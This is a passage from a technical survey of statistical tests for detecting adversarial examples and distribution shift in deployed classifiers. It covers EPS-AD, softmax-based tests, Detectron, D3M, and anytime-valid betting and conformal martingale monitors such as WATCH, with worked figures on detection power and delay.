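4. Compute the squared MMD between the clean set and the single query.

With one query, the formula in step 4 is

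Σ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ))/n² − (2/n) Σ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y))

The first term is the same for every query, and with a Gaussian kernel the last always equals 1, so only the middle term varies between queries. Despite its name, the MMD here is a per-input score that rises as the query's average similarity to the clean set falls.

Averaging over noise levels matters because a single level is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. On ImageNet, a detector that used the length of the gradient at one level had an AUROC of 0.48 at level 1, 0.88 at level 20 and 0.60 at level 100 against the same attack. EPS-AD reached at least 0.99 when it averaged over 20, 50 or 100 levels, but only 0.69 with ten.

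EPS-AD does not depend on the classifier it protects, but it needs adversarial examples for training. Zhang and colleagues trained its kernel, which contains a neural network, on 20,000 examples from two versions of FGSM and 10,000 clean images, then tested the detector on other attacks. With a budget of 4/255, its AUROC was at least 0.999 for all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 1.0000 for all 12 on ImageNet. With a budget of 1/255 on ImageNet, its AUROC ranged from 0.955 to 0.9997, while the best competing detector stayed below 0.88.

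These are excellent results for judging single images at a moderate false-alarm rate, but finding a few outliers in a batch requires a much lower rate. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.955 corresponds to a shift of 2.4 standard deviations between clean and adversarial images. The detector would catch 77 per cent of adversarial images at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, but only 19 per cent at the 0.05 per cent rate that Bonferroni requires for 100 queries. A batch of 100 with two adversarial images would then trigger an alarm 37 per cent of the time. Even an AUROC of 1.0000 doesn't establish that a detector meets the Bonferroni limit, because each test used only 500 clean images. If none of them raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.6 per cent, twelve times the limit.

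The method is also slow. On one graphics processor, it took 0.04 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 2.4 seconds per ImageNet image, so a batch of 100 ImageNet images would take about four minutes.

### How EPS-AD has held up

Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, which lowered the detector's AUROC from 1.0000 to 0.9154. At that setting the attack fooled the classifier only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent when it was not designed to evade the detector. They take this as a sign of robustness, since evading the detector made the attack fail. But nearly all the attack images used to calculate the 0.9154 failed to fool the classifier, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the detector catches images that succeed.

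The later paper *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists EPS-AD as a detector of gradient-based attacks only, and reports that attacks made with generative models evade earlier detectors. These attacks concentrate their changes in the detailed and conspicuous parts of an image instead of spreading them evenly. Wang and colleagues also measured EPS-AD at 397 seconds for 100 ImageNet images, compared with about 5 seconds for their own detector, PFD, which failed the adaptive test in the USAD experiments.

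*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied EPS-AD to attacks on programs that play Atari games, with 1,000 adversarial game screens per attack. In Pong, it detected 43 and 45 per cent of the screens from two newer attacks. In Seaquest, it detected 87 per cent of the screens from FGSM but between 49 and 74 per cent of those from each of the other attacks. EPS-AD detected FGSM almost perfectly on photographs, so part of the drop probably comes from the move to game screens.

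Zhou and colleagues say EPS-AD is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use diffusion models, but they did not test this themselves. They cite two papers, one of which is about defences that clean images instead of detecting attacks. The record of detectors in general is a stronger reason for caution. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner broke all ten detectors they examined in 2017.

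Conformal calibration does nothing to prevent this, because it controls only the false-alarm rate.

### Base rates

A per-input detector could flag each query with a low p-value, without pooling the scores. Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 queries are adversarial and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent per input. The detector flags about 50 of the 990 clean queries. Even if it catches all ten adversarial ones, about five out of six flagged queries are clean.

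The count of flagged queries isn't much use as a batch test either, because chance produces 50 flags, give or take 7, and the attack adds fewer than ten. But at a stricter level of 0.001, chance produces one flag, while adversarial inputs with a shift of 4 add about eight.

Batch tests have the same problem when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 batches contain an attack, a test at the 5 per cent level again raises about five false alarms for every real one, and each false alarm affects a whole batch.

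The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure addresses this problem by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean inputs among those it flags. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the queries with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds when the p-values share a calibration set, again on average over such sets.

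With α at 10 per cent and a shift of 4, the procedure would typically flag nine of the 1,000 queries, eight of them adversarial. With a shift of 2.4, it would find only about one of the ten adversarial queries. As a test of the whole batch, it has the same detection boundary as Bonferroni, so it is no better at detecting weak attacks. It does, however, add a list of suspect queries with a known error rate.

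### Locating adversarial inputs inside a flagged batch

An operator who already runs USAD might prefer to locate the adversarial inputs with the statistics that triggered the alarm. Zhou and colleagues show that both VD, which compares the spread of the features, and PCD, which compares their response to noise, are sums with one term per query. The operator could rank the queries by these terms, examine the highest-ranked and let the rest through, including most of the clean inputs in a flagged batch.

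For VD with a Gaussian kernel, let uⱼ be 1 minus the average similarity of query j to the other queries. The contribution of query j is

(V(Y) − V(X)) · (uⱼ − V(X)) / m

where V(X) and V(Y) are the estimated spreads of the reference set and the batch. If the batch is more spread out than the reference set, the queries least like the rest of the batch contribute most.

The toy case's reference set is 0, 1 and 2, and similarity halves with each unit of distance. In a batch of 0, 1, 2 and 6, the outlier, 6, contributes 50 per cent of VD, while 0, 1 and 2 contribute 21, 10 and 19 per cent. The outlier correctly ranks highest, but the clean queries also have positive contributions, so a positive value alone is no reason to block a query.

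The ranking can also be wrong. In a batch of 1, 10, 12 and 14, the only ordinary query is 1, yet it contributes the most, at 32 per cent, while the others contribute between 19 and 24 per cent each. This happens because VD's terms compare each query with the rest of the batch, and here the ordinary query differs most from the rest. PCD's terms also compare each query with the reference set, which should reduce the problem. A heavily adversarial batch is easy to detect, but a system that uses this ranking might then release the wrong inputs.

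Zhou and colleagues note that their guarantees still apply only to the batch, and they leave a formal analysis of single inputs to future work. One difficulty is that a clean batch triggers a false alarm because some of its inputs look unusual, and the ranking puts those inputs first. A p-value that is valid for a random clean input is therefore too low, on average, for a clean input in a flagged batch. New evidence would avoid this problem, such as scores from a second detector that are unrelated to the first detector's scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest following USAD with a per-input detector, though most such detectors respond to some of the same traces.

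## Tests that use the classifier's own outputs

For every input, a deployed classifier already computes one softmax output per class. The outputs are between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and serve as the classifier's confidence in each class. Researchers who study distribution shift in general, mostly without considering an attacker, have built batch tests on these outputs.

### The softmax test

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect shifts in MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested ten kinds of alteration, including FGSM adversarial examples, random noise, rotated and zoomed images, and the removal of images from one class. Each nominally affected 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the data. Batches contained 10 to 10,000 test images, and every test had an intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

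The best test overall compared softmax outputs one class at a time:

1. Run the classifier on the reference images and on the batch.
2. For each class, compare the two sets of outputs with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30 per cent of reference images but 75 per cent of queries have a "cat" output below 0.01, the gap at that point is 0.45.
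3. Flag the batch if the smallest p-value is below α/c, where c is the number of classes.

Step 3 is the Bonferroni correction from the previous section, applied to classes instead of queries. With ten classes and α at 5 per cent, the test flags a batch only if at least one class has a p-value below 0.5 per cent. If the reference set is very large, this requires a gap of about 0.52 in a batch of ten, 0.24 in a batch of 50 and 0.05 in a batch of 1,000. Detecting the same gap takes about 1.8 times as many queries with 1,000 classes as with ten.

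In a mixed batch, the expected gap is proportional to the adversarial share η. No gap can exceed 1, so if 10 per cent of the batch is adversarial, the expected gap is at most 0.1. The test needs about 300 queries before its threshold falls to 0.1, even if the adversarial outputs look nothing like clean ones.

### How detection changed with size and share

The first three rows of the next table are averages over all ten kinds of shift. The last row covers only FGSM and is averaged over the three shares.

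| Data altered | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 50 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 15% | 24% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 28% | 52% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 41% | 61% | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| FGSM, all shares | 13% | 27% | 40% | 43% | 83% | 90% |

Each FGSM figure probably comes from only 30 runs (two datasets, three shares of altered images and five random splits of the data). A third of those runs altered 10 per cent of the images, so the FGSM row understates how well the test detects fully adversarial batches.

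The 10 per cent row, however, overstates the test's detection rate, because two of the ten kinds of shift always included a large change, whatever the nominal share. In one, every image showed the same class, and in the other, half the images were rotated, moved or zoomed. The test detected these two in nearly every batch of 50. Without them, its detection rate at a 10 per cent share falls to between 5 and 10 per cent for batches of 50, hardly above the false-alarm rate, and to about 43 per cent for batches of 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit such low shares better.

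The choice of test mattered as much as the choice of outputs. Across all shifts and shares, the KS tests detected 47 per cent of shifts with 50 images, while an MMD test on the same softmax outputs detected 25 per cent. The MMD test used the median heuristic, which may explain part of the difference, because confident outputs cluster by class as semantic features do. A test on the predicted labels alone detected 12 per cent.

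In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) repeated the softmax test on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. The test's AUROC for telling shifted batches from clean ones, averaged over several kinds of shift, was 0.61 for batches of 10, 0.87 for batches of 50 and 1.00 for batches of 1,000.

They also proposed a test that uses only the classifier's overall confidence. It stores ten confidence thresholds and the share of clean images that exceeds each one, then adds up how far the batch falls short of those shares. Its AUROC was 0.78 for batches of 10 and 0.95 for batches of 50. It is also much faster than the softmax test because it doesn't use the reference images once it has the thresholds. In a simulation with a million reference images, it took less than a thousandth of a second per batch, while the softmax test took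 95 seconds.

This test responds only to falling confidence. The adversarial examples in the experiment had budgets of at most 0.0005, which is about 60 times smaller than the common 8/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Attacks this weak can push an image only just past a decision boundary, where confidence is low. With a normal budget, PGD keeps raising the error after the label has changed and can leave the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. The test could miss a batch of such examples, however large the batch is.

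### Detectron: training classifiers to disagree

A change in the outputs does not have to mean that the classifier has become less reliable. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced Detectron to find shifts that could make it so. Detectron tries to train new classifiers that perform well on known data but contradict the deployed classifier on the batch:

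1. Make a copy of the deployed classifier.
2. Train the copy on the original training data and the batch together. On the training data it should give the correct labels, and on the batch it should give any label except the deployed classifier's.
3. Stop after at most ten passes through the data, or earlier if accuracy on separate clean data drops by more than 5 per cent.
4. Remove the queries on which the copy now disagrees with the deployed classifier, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Repeat until there are five copies or no queries remain.
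5. Calculate the disagreement rate, which is the fraction of the batch on which at least one copy disagrees. Flag the batch if this exceeds the 95th percentile of the rates for 100 clean batches of the same size, each put through steps 1 to 4.

For each query, the copy's training loss is

−Σ log pⱼ / (c − 1)

where pⱼ is the probability that the copy gives class j, and the sum runs over every class except the deployed classifier's label. The loss is lowest when that label has probability zero and the other classes share the probability equally. Each query has a weight of only 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than getting one more training label right.

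Because of this weighting, the disagreement rate reveals a shift. If the batch is clean, the training data contain many similar images, and a copy that labels them correctly will usually agree with the deployed classifier on the queries. To disagree, it must memorise individual queries, which tends to reduce its accuracy on other clean images. The training data constrain the copy's answers much less on a shifted batch, so it can disagree there with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

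Detectron trains on all the queries and measures disagreement on the same ones, whereas tests with learned kernels split the batch. Reusing the queries exaggerates the disagreement, but it does so in the same way in the 100 clean runs, so the comparison remains fair. With 100 runs, the actual false-alarm rate can easily be two percentage points higher or lower than intended.

A second version of Detectron averages the class probabilities of the deployed classifier and its copies, then computes the entropy of each average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It uses a KS test to compare these entropies with those for clean inputs. Entropy captures smaller differences than the disagreement rate, which can take only 11 values for a batch of ten.

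### Results with 10, 20 and 50 inputs

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three natural shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is the newer imitation of CIFAR-10 described earlier, Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals, and UCI Heart Disease contains patient records from different countries. Each table cell gives the detection rates, in per cent, for batches of 10, 20 and 50.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | UCI Heart Disease |
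|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| MMD-D | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 | 9 / 12 / 27 |
| Classifier trained to recognise the batch | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| Softmax test | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 | 13 / 22 / 46 |

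With ten images from Camelyon17, Detectron detected almost every shifted batch, while the best alternative detected 42 per cent. On CIFAR-10.1, much of its advantage over the softmax test seems to come from using several classifiers. An ordinary ensemble, whose members differ only in their random seed, did almost as well as Detectron with 10 or 20 images.

Some of the comparisons are less convincing. MMD-D lost power on CIFAR-10.1 as the batch grew, which suggests that its training failed or that its high detection rate at ten images was partly due to false alarms. On the heart data, Detectron used decision trees while most of the alternatives used a neural network, so the choice of model may explain part of the gap.

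Detectron's results also depend on the classifier. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, reran it with a small network that classified only about 63 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The disagreement version detected none of the CIFAR-10.1 batches at any of the three sizes. The entropy version detected between 40 and 60 per cent of them, but none of the Camelyon17 batches. With only ten tests per setting, the exact rates are very uncertain, but the difference from the 97 per cent or more on Camelyon17 is too large to be chance.

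### The cost of training for every batch

Training five copies for ten passes each takes 50 passes through the data for every batch. Training the original CIFAR-10 classifier took 200 passes, so one test can require up to a quarter as much computation. The 100 clean runs can require as much computation as training the classifier 25 times for each batch size, although the operator can complete them before deployment.

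Shorter training may be enough. With 100 queries, Ginsberg and colleagues separated CIFAR-10.1 from clean batches almost perfectly after only ten training steps of 512 images each. Training for too long makes the test useless, because the copies eventually learn to disagree on every query in clean batches too.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that requires no training at test time. D3M gives the classifier a final layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each input. It draws many sets of random labels from these outputs, measures how often each set differs from the classifier's usual labels, and compares the highest rate with the highest rates from clean batches. It runs the classifier once per batch and needs no access to the training data.

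Nguyen and colleagues found that draws from D3M's final layer mostly agreed with the usual label, so D3M also picks each label at random according to its probability. As a result, D3M's disagreement, unlike Detectron's, comes mainly from inputs the classifier is unsure about. Like the confidence test on ImageNet, D3M could therefore miss adversarial inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

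### A correction to the training objective

Detectron trains with a smooth substitute for the number of disagreements, because that number changes in jumps and gradient-based training needs a smooth objective. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that this substitute is inconsistent when there are more than two classes. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible classifier, minimising it can fail to give the best trade-off between disagreement on the batch and agreement on clean data.

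For example, suppose there are ten classes, one kind of image occurs in both the training data and the batch, and disagreeing on it in the batch counts twice as much as agreeing on it in the training data. The copy should then change the image's label. But the old loss, combined with the usual loss on the training data, is lowest when the original label has a probability of 33 per cent and the other nine have 7.4 per cent each. The original label is still the most probable, so the copy doesn't disagree.

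The corrected loss is

−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the copy gives the deployed classifier's label. This lowers p without requiring the other classes to share the rest equally. In the example, the best value of p is still 33 per cent, but the copy can now put the other 67 per cent on a single class and change its label. It could also spread the 67 per cent evenly at no extra loss, and then the label would stay the same. That possibility appears to contradict the paper's theorem that the new loss is always consistent, although the new loss does remove the pressure that caused the failure.

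Marchant and colleagues compared the two losses on the heart data, using five levels of disease severity as classes. The correction raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50. If the disagreement rates were normally distributed, the power of a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would rise from about 37 to 59 per cent with 10 patients and from about 61 to 92 per cent with 20. The losses are identical when there are only two classes, so the correction would not change the earlier two-class results for Camelyon17 and the heart data.

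### What carries over to adversarial batches

The methods for controlling false alarms apply to these tests unchanged, because they depend only on clean data. The softmax test needs only confidence scores, so customers without access to semantic features can often run it.

Detectron might work on adversarial examples. It adapts PQ learning, a theory by Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) that gives guarantees for arbitrary test inputs, including adversarial ones. But the theory assumes two classes, noise-free labels and perfect training, and its guarantees do not extend to Detectron as built. An adversarial image also resembles clean images of its true class, so a copy of the deployed classifier may easily learn to reject the wrong label. Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron only on natural shifts, so its ability to detect adversarial examples remains a conjecture.

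Ginsberg and colleagues also tested only batches in which every input came from the shifted source. In a mixed batch, detection would depend heavily on how often the copies disagree on clean inputs. Suppose that a batch of 50 contains ten adversarial images and the copies disagree on all ten. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest disagreement on half of all clean images as a guide for when to stop training. At that level, the adversarial images raise the expected number of disagreements only from 25 to 30, and the test flags about 40 per cent of such batches. If the copies disagree on only a tenth of clean images, the number rises from 5 to 14, and the test flags nearly all such batches. Shorter training might therefore suit mixed batches better, provided that the copies still learn to disagree on the adversarial images.

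Disagreement could also help an operator locate the attack after an alarm. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the deployed classifier's errors tended to be among the queries the copies disagreed on first, so the operator could check those queries before the rest.

Ginsberg and colleagues count Detectron's alarms on CIFAR-10.1 as successes, because their classifier's accuracy fell from 87 to 77 per cent on the new images. An operator looking only for attacks would count them as false alarms. Detectron raised far more of them than USAD's two statistics did in batches of the same size.

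The main weakness of these tests is that they measure the classifier's outputs, which an attacker chooses inputs to manipulate. The softmax test cannot detect an attack that leaves the distribution of these outputs unchanged, even if every predicted label is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues considered shifts that do this unlikely without an adversary, and stated that they were not offering their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks.

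Detectron may be harder to evade because it trains its copies only after the batch arrives, so an attacker cannot examine them in advance. In the closest experiment, Marchant and colleagues attacked up to half of the inputs, but for a different application, estimating a classifier's error rate on new data. In every case where half the inputs were attacked, they found more disagreement using their corrected loss than using either of two older losses. They did not measure how often a shift detector would have flagged the attacked data.

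## Testing a stream without a fixed batch size

A detector that tests one batch after another can raise a false alarm on each one. Even if every input is clean, twenty independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). A detector that uses a queue, such as DDAD, runs a new test whenever the queue fills. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any fixed-sample test repeated over an endless stream eventually raises a false alarm.

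An operator who plans 20 tests can run each at a significance level of 0.25 per cent. In the one-score model, where adversarial inputs score one standard deviation above clean ones, this cuts the chance of detecting a 20 per cent adversarial share in a batch of 50 from 41 to 8 per cent. If the stream has no end, the levels must keep shrinking so that their sum stays below 5 per cent. A level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for batch k achieves this, but the level for the thousandth batch is then one in 20 million.

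Sliding windows raise more false alarms than separate batches. If a window of 50 moves forward one query at a time, 1,000 clean queries produce 951 tests, and at least one exceeds the ordinary 5 per cent threshold about 98 per cent of the time. Dividing 5 per cent by 951 is too strict a correction, because neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 queries. It sets the threshold at 3.9 standard errors, but about 3.4 is enough to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent.

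An operator can set a threshold by running the detector on many clean streams and recording its highest output on each. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses the 97th percentile of the highest outputs from 50 clean streams. That percentile depends mainly on the top two streams, so the threshold is noisy. The threshold also applies only to streams of the same length as the simulated ones.

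### Betting against clean traffic

An anytime-valid test has one false-alarm guarantee for the whole stream, however often the operator looks at the result. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, build such tests from imaginary bets:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each query arrives, choose a bet that cannot make a profit on average if the query is clean.
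3. When the query arrives, multiply the wealth by the outcome of the bet, which is never negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5 per cent.

A simple bet compares each query's score with the score of a fresh reference input. The test multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ if the query scores higher and by 1 − λ if it scores lower, where λ is the stake. If both inputs are clean, the query scores higher half the time, so the wealth is multiplied by 1 on average.

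Suppose λ is 0.5 and the query scores higher in the first two pairs, lower in the third and higher in the next eight. The wealth goes through these values:

1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80, 5.70, 8.54, 12.8, 19.2, 28.8

The alarm goes off at the eleventh pair. A test fixed in advance at 11 pairs would give this result a p-value of 0.6 per cent, so the betting test requires considerably more evidence. This stricter requirement lets the operator check the test after every pair.

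The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939:

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Since no bet makes a profit on average, the average final wealth is at most 1. If the wealth reaches 20 with probability p, those runs alone contribute at least 20p to the average, so p is at most 1/20.

The stake affects the test's power but not this guarantee. If every query is adversarial, the query scores higher than the reference input 76 per cent of the time, and a stake of 0.5 is close to ideal. If only 20 per cent of queries are adversarial, the query scores higher just 55 per cent of the time. A stake of 0.5 then reduces the logarithm of the wealth by an average of 0.087 per pair, so the alarm will probably never go off. The best stake for that share is about 0.10. A practical test therefore has to adjust its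 stake using the results of earlier pairs.

### The kernel two-sample test by betting

Shekhar and Ramdas's kernel test learns both the stake and what to bet on. It uses a witness function g, which is high for inputs that resemble earlier reference inputs and low for those that resemble earlier queries. For each new pair of a reference input x and a query y, it multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ[g(x) − g(y)]

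It uses the pair to update g and λ only after that. The values of g lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so the wealth can't become negative. If both inputs are clean, swapping them makes no difference, so the bracket averages zero regardless of how g has been trained.

Because of this order, the method can use every query for both testing and training without splitting the data. The test also needs no shuffling, but its total computing time still grows with the square of the number of pairs.

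However, each query needs a fresh reference input, so a stored set of 10,000 lasts for only 10,000 queries. Reusing inputs would break the independence that the guarantee requires.

Shekhar and Ramdas tested the method on normally distributed data. In the main experiment, the data had ten dimensions, one of which shifted by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. The test stopped sooner for larger shifts without needing their size as an input, whereas an ordinary permutation test needs a sample size chosen in advance.

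*Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (Ramdas, 2026) compares this test with newer ones. The newer tests estimate the probability c that an input is a reference input and multiply the wealth by 4c(x)[1 − c(y)]. If c(x) is 0.7 and c(y) is 0.4, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.68. One version estimates c with kernels, and another divides the input space into cells and counts the inputs of each kind in each cell. The table lists the average number of pairs before an alarm at the 5 per cent level, over 400 runs capped at 1,000 pairs each.

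| Difference between the two streams | Kernel test of 2021 | Kernel predictor | Cell counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 1 | 53 | 38 | 31 |
| Mean shifted by 0.5 | 148 | 130 | 129 |
| Standard deviation 1.5 instead of 1 | 170 | 143 | 245 |
| Ten dimensions, one shifted by 0.5 | 325 | 214 | 182 |

The first row shows the one-score model with only adversarial queries. A fixed test on the average score would need about 17 pairs for 90 per cent power, but the operator would have to know that adversarial scores are higher and could look only once. The 2021 test raised a false alarm in 0.3 to 2.3 per cent of runs of 1,000 clean pairs, below the permitted 5 per cent.

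### Delay in a diluted stream

The expected delay follows from how fast the wealth grows. If its logarithm rises by G per query on average, reaching 1/α takes about

ln(1/α)/G

queries. For α = 5 per cent the numerator is 3.0. Reducing α to 0.1 per cent raises it to 6.9, so the delay is 2.3 times as long.

In the simple bet, suppose the query scores higher with probability 1/2 + δ. The best stake is 2δ, which makes G about 2δ² when δ is small. Mixing in clean queries multiplies δ by the adversarial share η, so G is proportional to η² and the delay to 1/η². In the one-score model, δ is 0.26η and the delay is about 22/η² pairs.

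A better bet reduces the constant. Ramdas proves that with plentiful reference inputs, G cannot exceed the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P in the long run. This divergence is the average, over queries from Q, of the log ratio of a query's probability under Q to its probability under P. When the share is small, the divergence is also roughly proportional to η². The next table gives approximate delays in the one-score model for the simple bet with its best stake and for a bettor who knows both distributions exactly.

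| Adversarial share | Simple bet | Best possible bet | Adversarial queries among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 550 | 114 | 23 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 410 | 41 |
| 1% | 220,000 | 36,000 | 360 |

The number of inputs needed to detect an attack in a stream therefore grows with 1/η², where η is the share of adversarial inputs, just as the required size of a fixed batch does. But with a stream, the operator doesn't have to guess η in advance.

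For the kernel test, Shekhar and Ramdas bound the expected delay by a constant times σ² ln(1/(αΔ))/Δ², plus a smaller term. Here Δ is the MMD and σ² measures how much the payoffs vary. Dilution replaces Δ with ηΔ, so the delay again grows with 1/η², apart from the logarithm. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of a different detector, whose delay was proportional to 1/κ² for small shifts of size κ and to 1/κ for medium ones.

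Extreme outliers are an exception. Suppose every adversarial input reaches a score that only one in 2,000 clean inputs reaches. The best bet on this event then detects the shift after about 53 queries when 2 per cent of queries are adversarial, and after about 136 when 1 per cent are. Halving the adversarial share therefore multiplies the delay by 2.6 instead of four, but only if the per-input score already separates adversarial from clean inputs very well.

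### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale bets on p-values instead of pairs. It ranks each query's score among all earlier scores, including those of earlier queries, and breaks ties at random. If all inputs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bettor multiplies the wealth by h(p), where the betting function h averages 1 over that range. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) applies Ville's inequality to this wealth, so an alarm at 1/α still has a false-alarm probability of at most α.

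This method doesn't use up reference inputs, but the operator has to be careful about what the score learns from earlier data. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, give the example of a score that is 0 for every input already seen and 1 for any other. The newest input then always ranks first, even if it is clean. They avoid this by letting the score learn only from earlier ranks.

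The choice of betting function determines which attacks the test can detect. One common choice is

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

With ε = −1, small p-values increase the wealth by at most half per query, so it takes at least 12 queries to reach 100, the alarm level for α = 1 per cent. Dilution is a serious problem for this bet, because even if every adversarial input had a p-value of almost zero, the logarithm of the wealth would fall on average whenever fewer than 10 per cent of queries were adversarial.

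*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes another option, the power martingale, which suits rare outliers better. Its betting function is κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.15, a single p-value of 1/2,000 multiplies the wealth by 96. But a typical clean query cuts the wealth by about two-thirds, so four or five of them cancel the gain. A κ closer to 1 reduces both effects.

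### Attacks that begin later

The delays so far are for an attack that begins when the test does. A deployed detector may process clean traffic for months before an attack, and the wealth usually falls during that time, even though its expected value stays at 1. With a stake of 0.5, one win and one loss multiply the wealth by 0.75. After 100 clean pairs, half of them wins, the wealth is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 0.0000006.

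If a fully adversarial attack then begins, the test needs about 122 pairs to raise an alarm instead of 21, because its wealth first has to recover. After 1,000 clean pairs, the test needs about 1,030. A test that learns its stake loses less wealth, because it soon bets very little while traffic is clean. It may still react slowly to an attack, because it has learned its stake mostly from clean traffic.

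*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) also notes that its conformal test martingales lose wealth while the data remain exchangeable. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the resulting delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the length of the clean period before it. In their example, the delay is at least about 9 per cent of that period, even though the betting function exactly matches the change.

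The remedy is to restart the bet repeatedly. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, developed in the 1960s, places one new unit of wealth at every step and adds up what all these units are now worth:

Σ Mₜ/Mᵢ, summed over all earlier times i

Here Mₜ is the wealth of the original bet at time t. The unit placed just before the attack has lost no wealth during the clean period. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold γ.

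Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but a test that restarts may be certain to raise one eventually. Its guarantee is instead that the average time before the first false alarm is at least γ inputs. That average would still allow frequent early alarms, balanced by a few very long runs, so Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove, for their version, that the chance of a false alarm within the first m inputs is at most m/γ. With γ = 20,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 inputs is at most 5 per cent.

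In the simple bet with a stake of 0.5, this threshold gives a delay of about 70 pairs, however long the clean period was. That is more than the 21 pairs for an attack at the start, but far less than 1,030.

Restarts don't help much if the bet is poorly matched to the attack. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that older conformal versions can then need a number of inputs that grows with √γ to detect the attack. Their method learns which ranks have become more common and spreads its wealth over many betting functions. In the long run, its detection delay is at most about ln γ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

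They also have a version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It divides the initial wealth among all possible starting times, and its delay grows only with the logarithm of the clean period's length. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting cut the median delay about 350-fold for the latest change tested.

A conformal test can also detect an attack for only a limited time, because attacked queries join the history against which it ranks later ones. If the attack continues long enough, adversarial inputs look normal. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method with a lifetime limit on false alarms that holds for every clean distribution can be certain to detect every change that follows a fixed number of clean inputs. Stored reference inputs help because they count as clean history.

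### WATCH

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) adapted conformal test martingales to monitor deployed models without raising an alarm at every harmless shift. WATCH runs two martingales in parallel. One uses only the inputs, and the other uses a score that compares the model's prediction with the true answer, such as the size of the error.

When the first martingale detects that the inputs have changed, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and weights the stored inputs accordingly when it computes p-values. If the weights account for the change, the second martingale stays low. If it rises anyway, WATCH raises an alarm, because either the change is too extreme to correct or the relation between inputs and answers has changed.

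Prinster and colleagues measured how many inputs it took to detect a harmful change after it occurred, using three datasets on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. With the chance of a false alarm limited to 1 per cent, WATCH took 116 to 190 inputs on average, while a betting test that tracked prediction errors directly took 537 to 803. The Shiryaev–Roberts version of WATCH took 102 to 156, with an average of at least 20,000 inputs before a false alarm.

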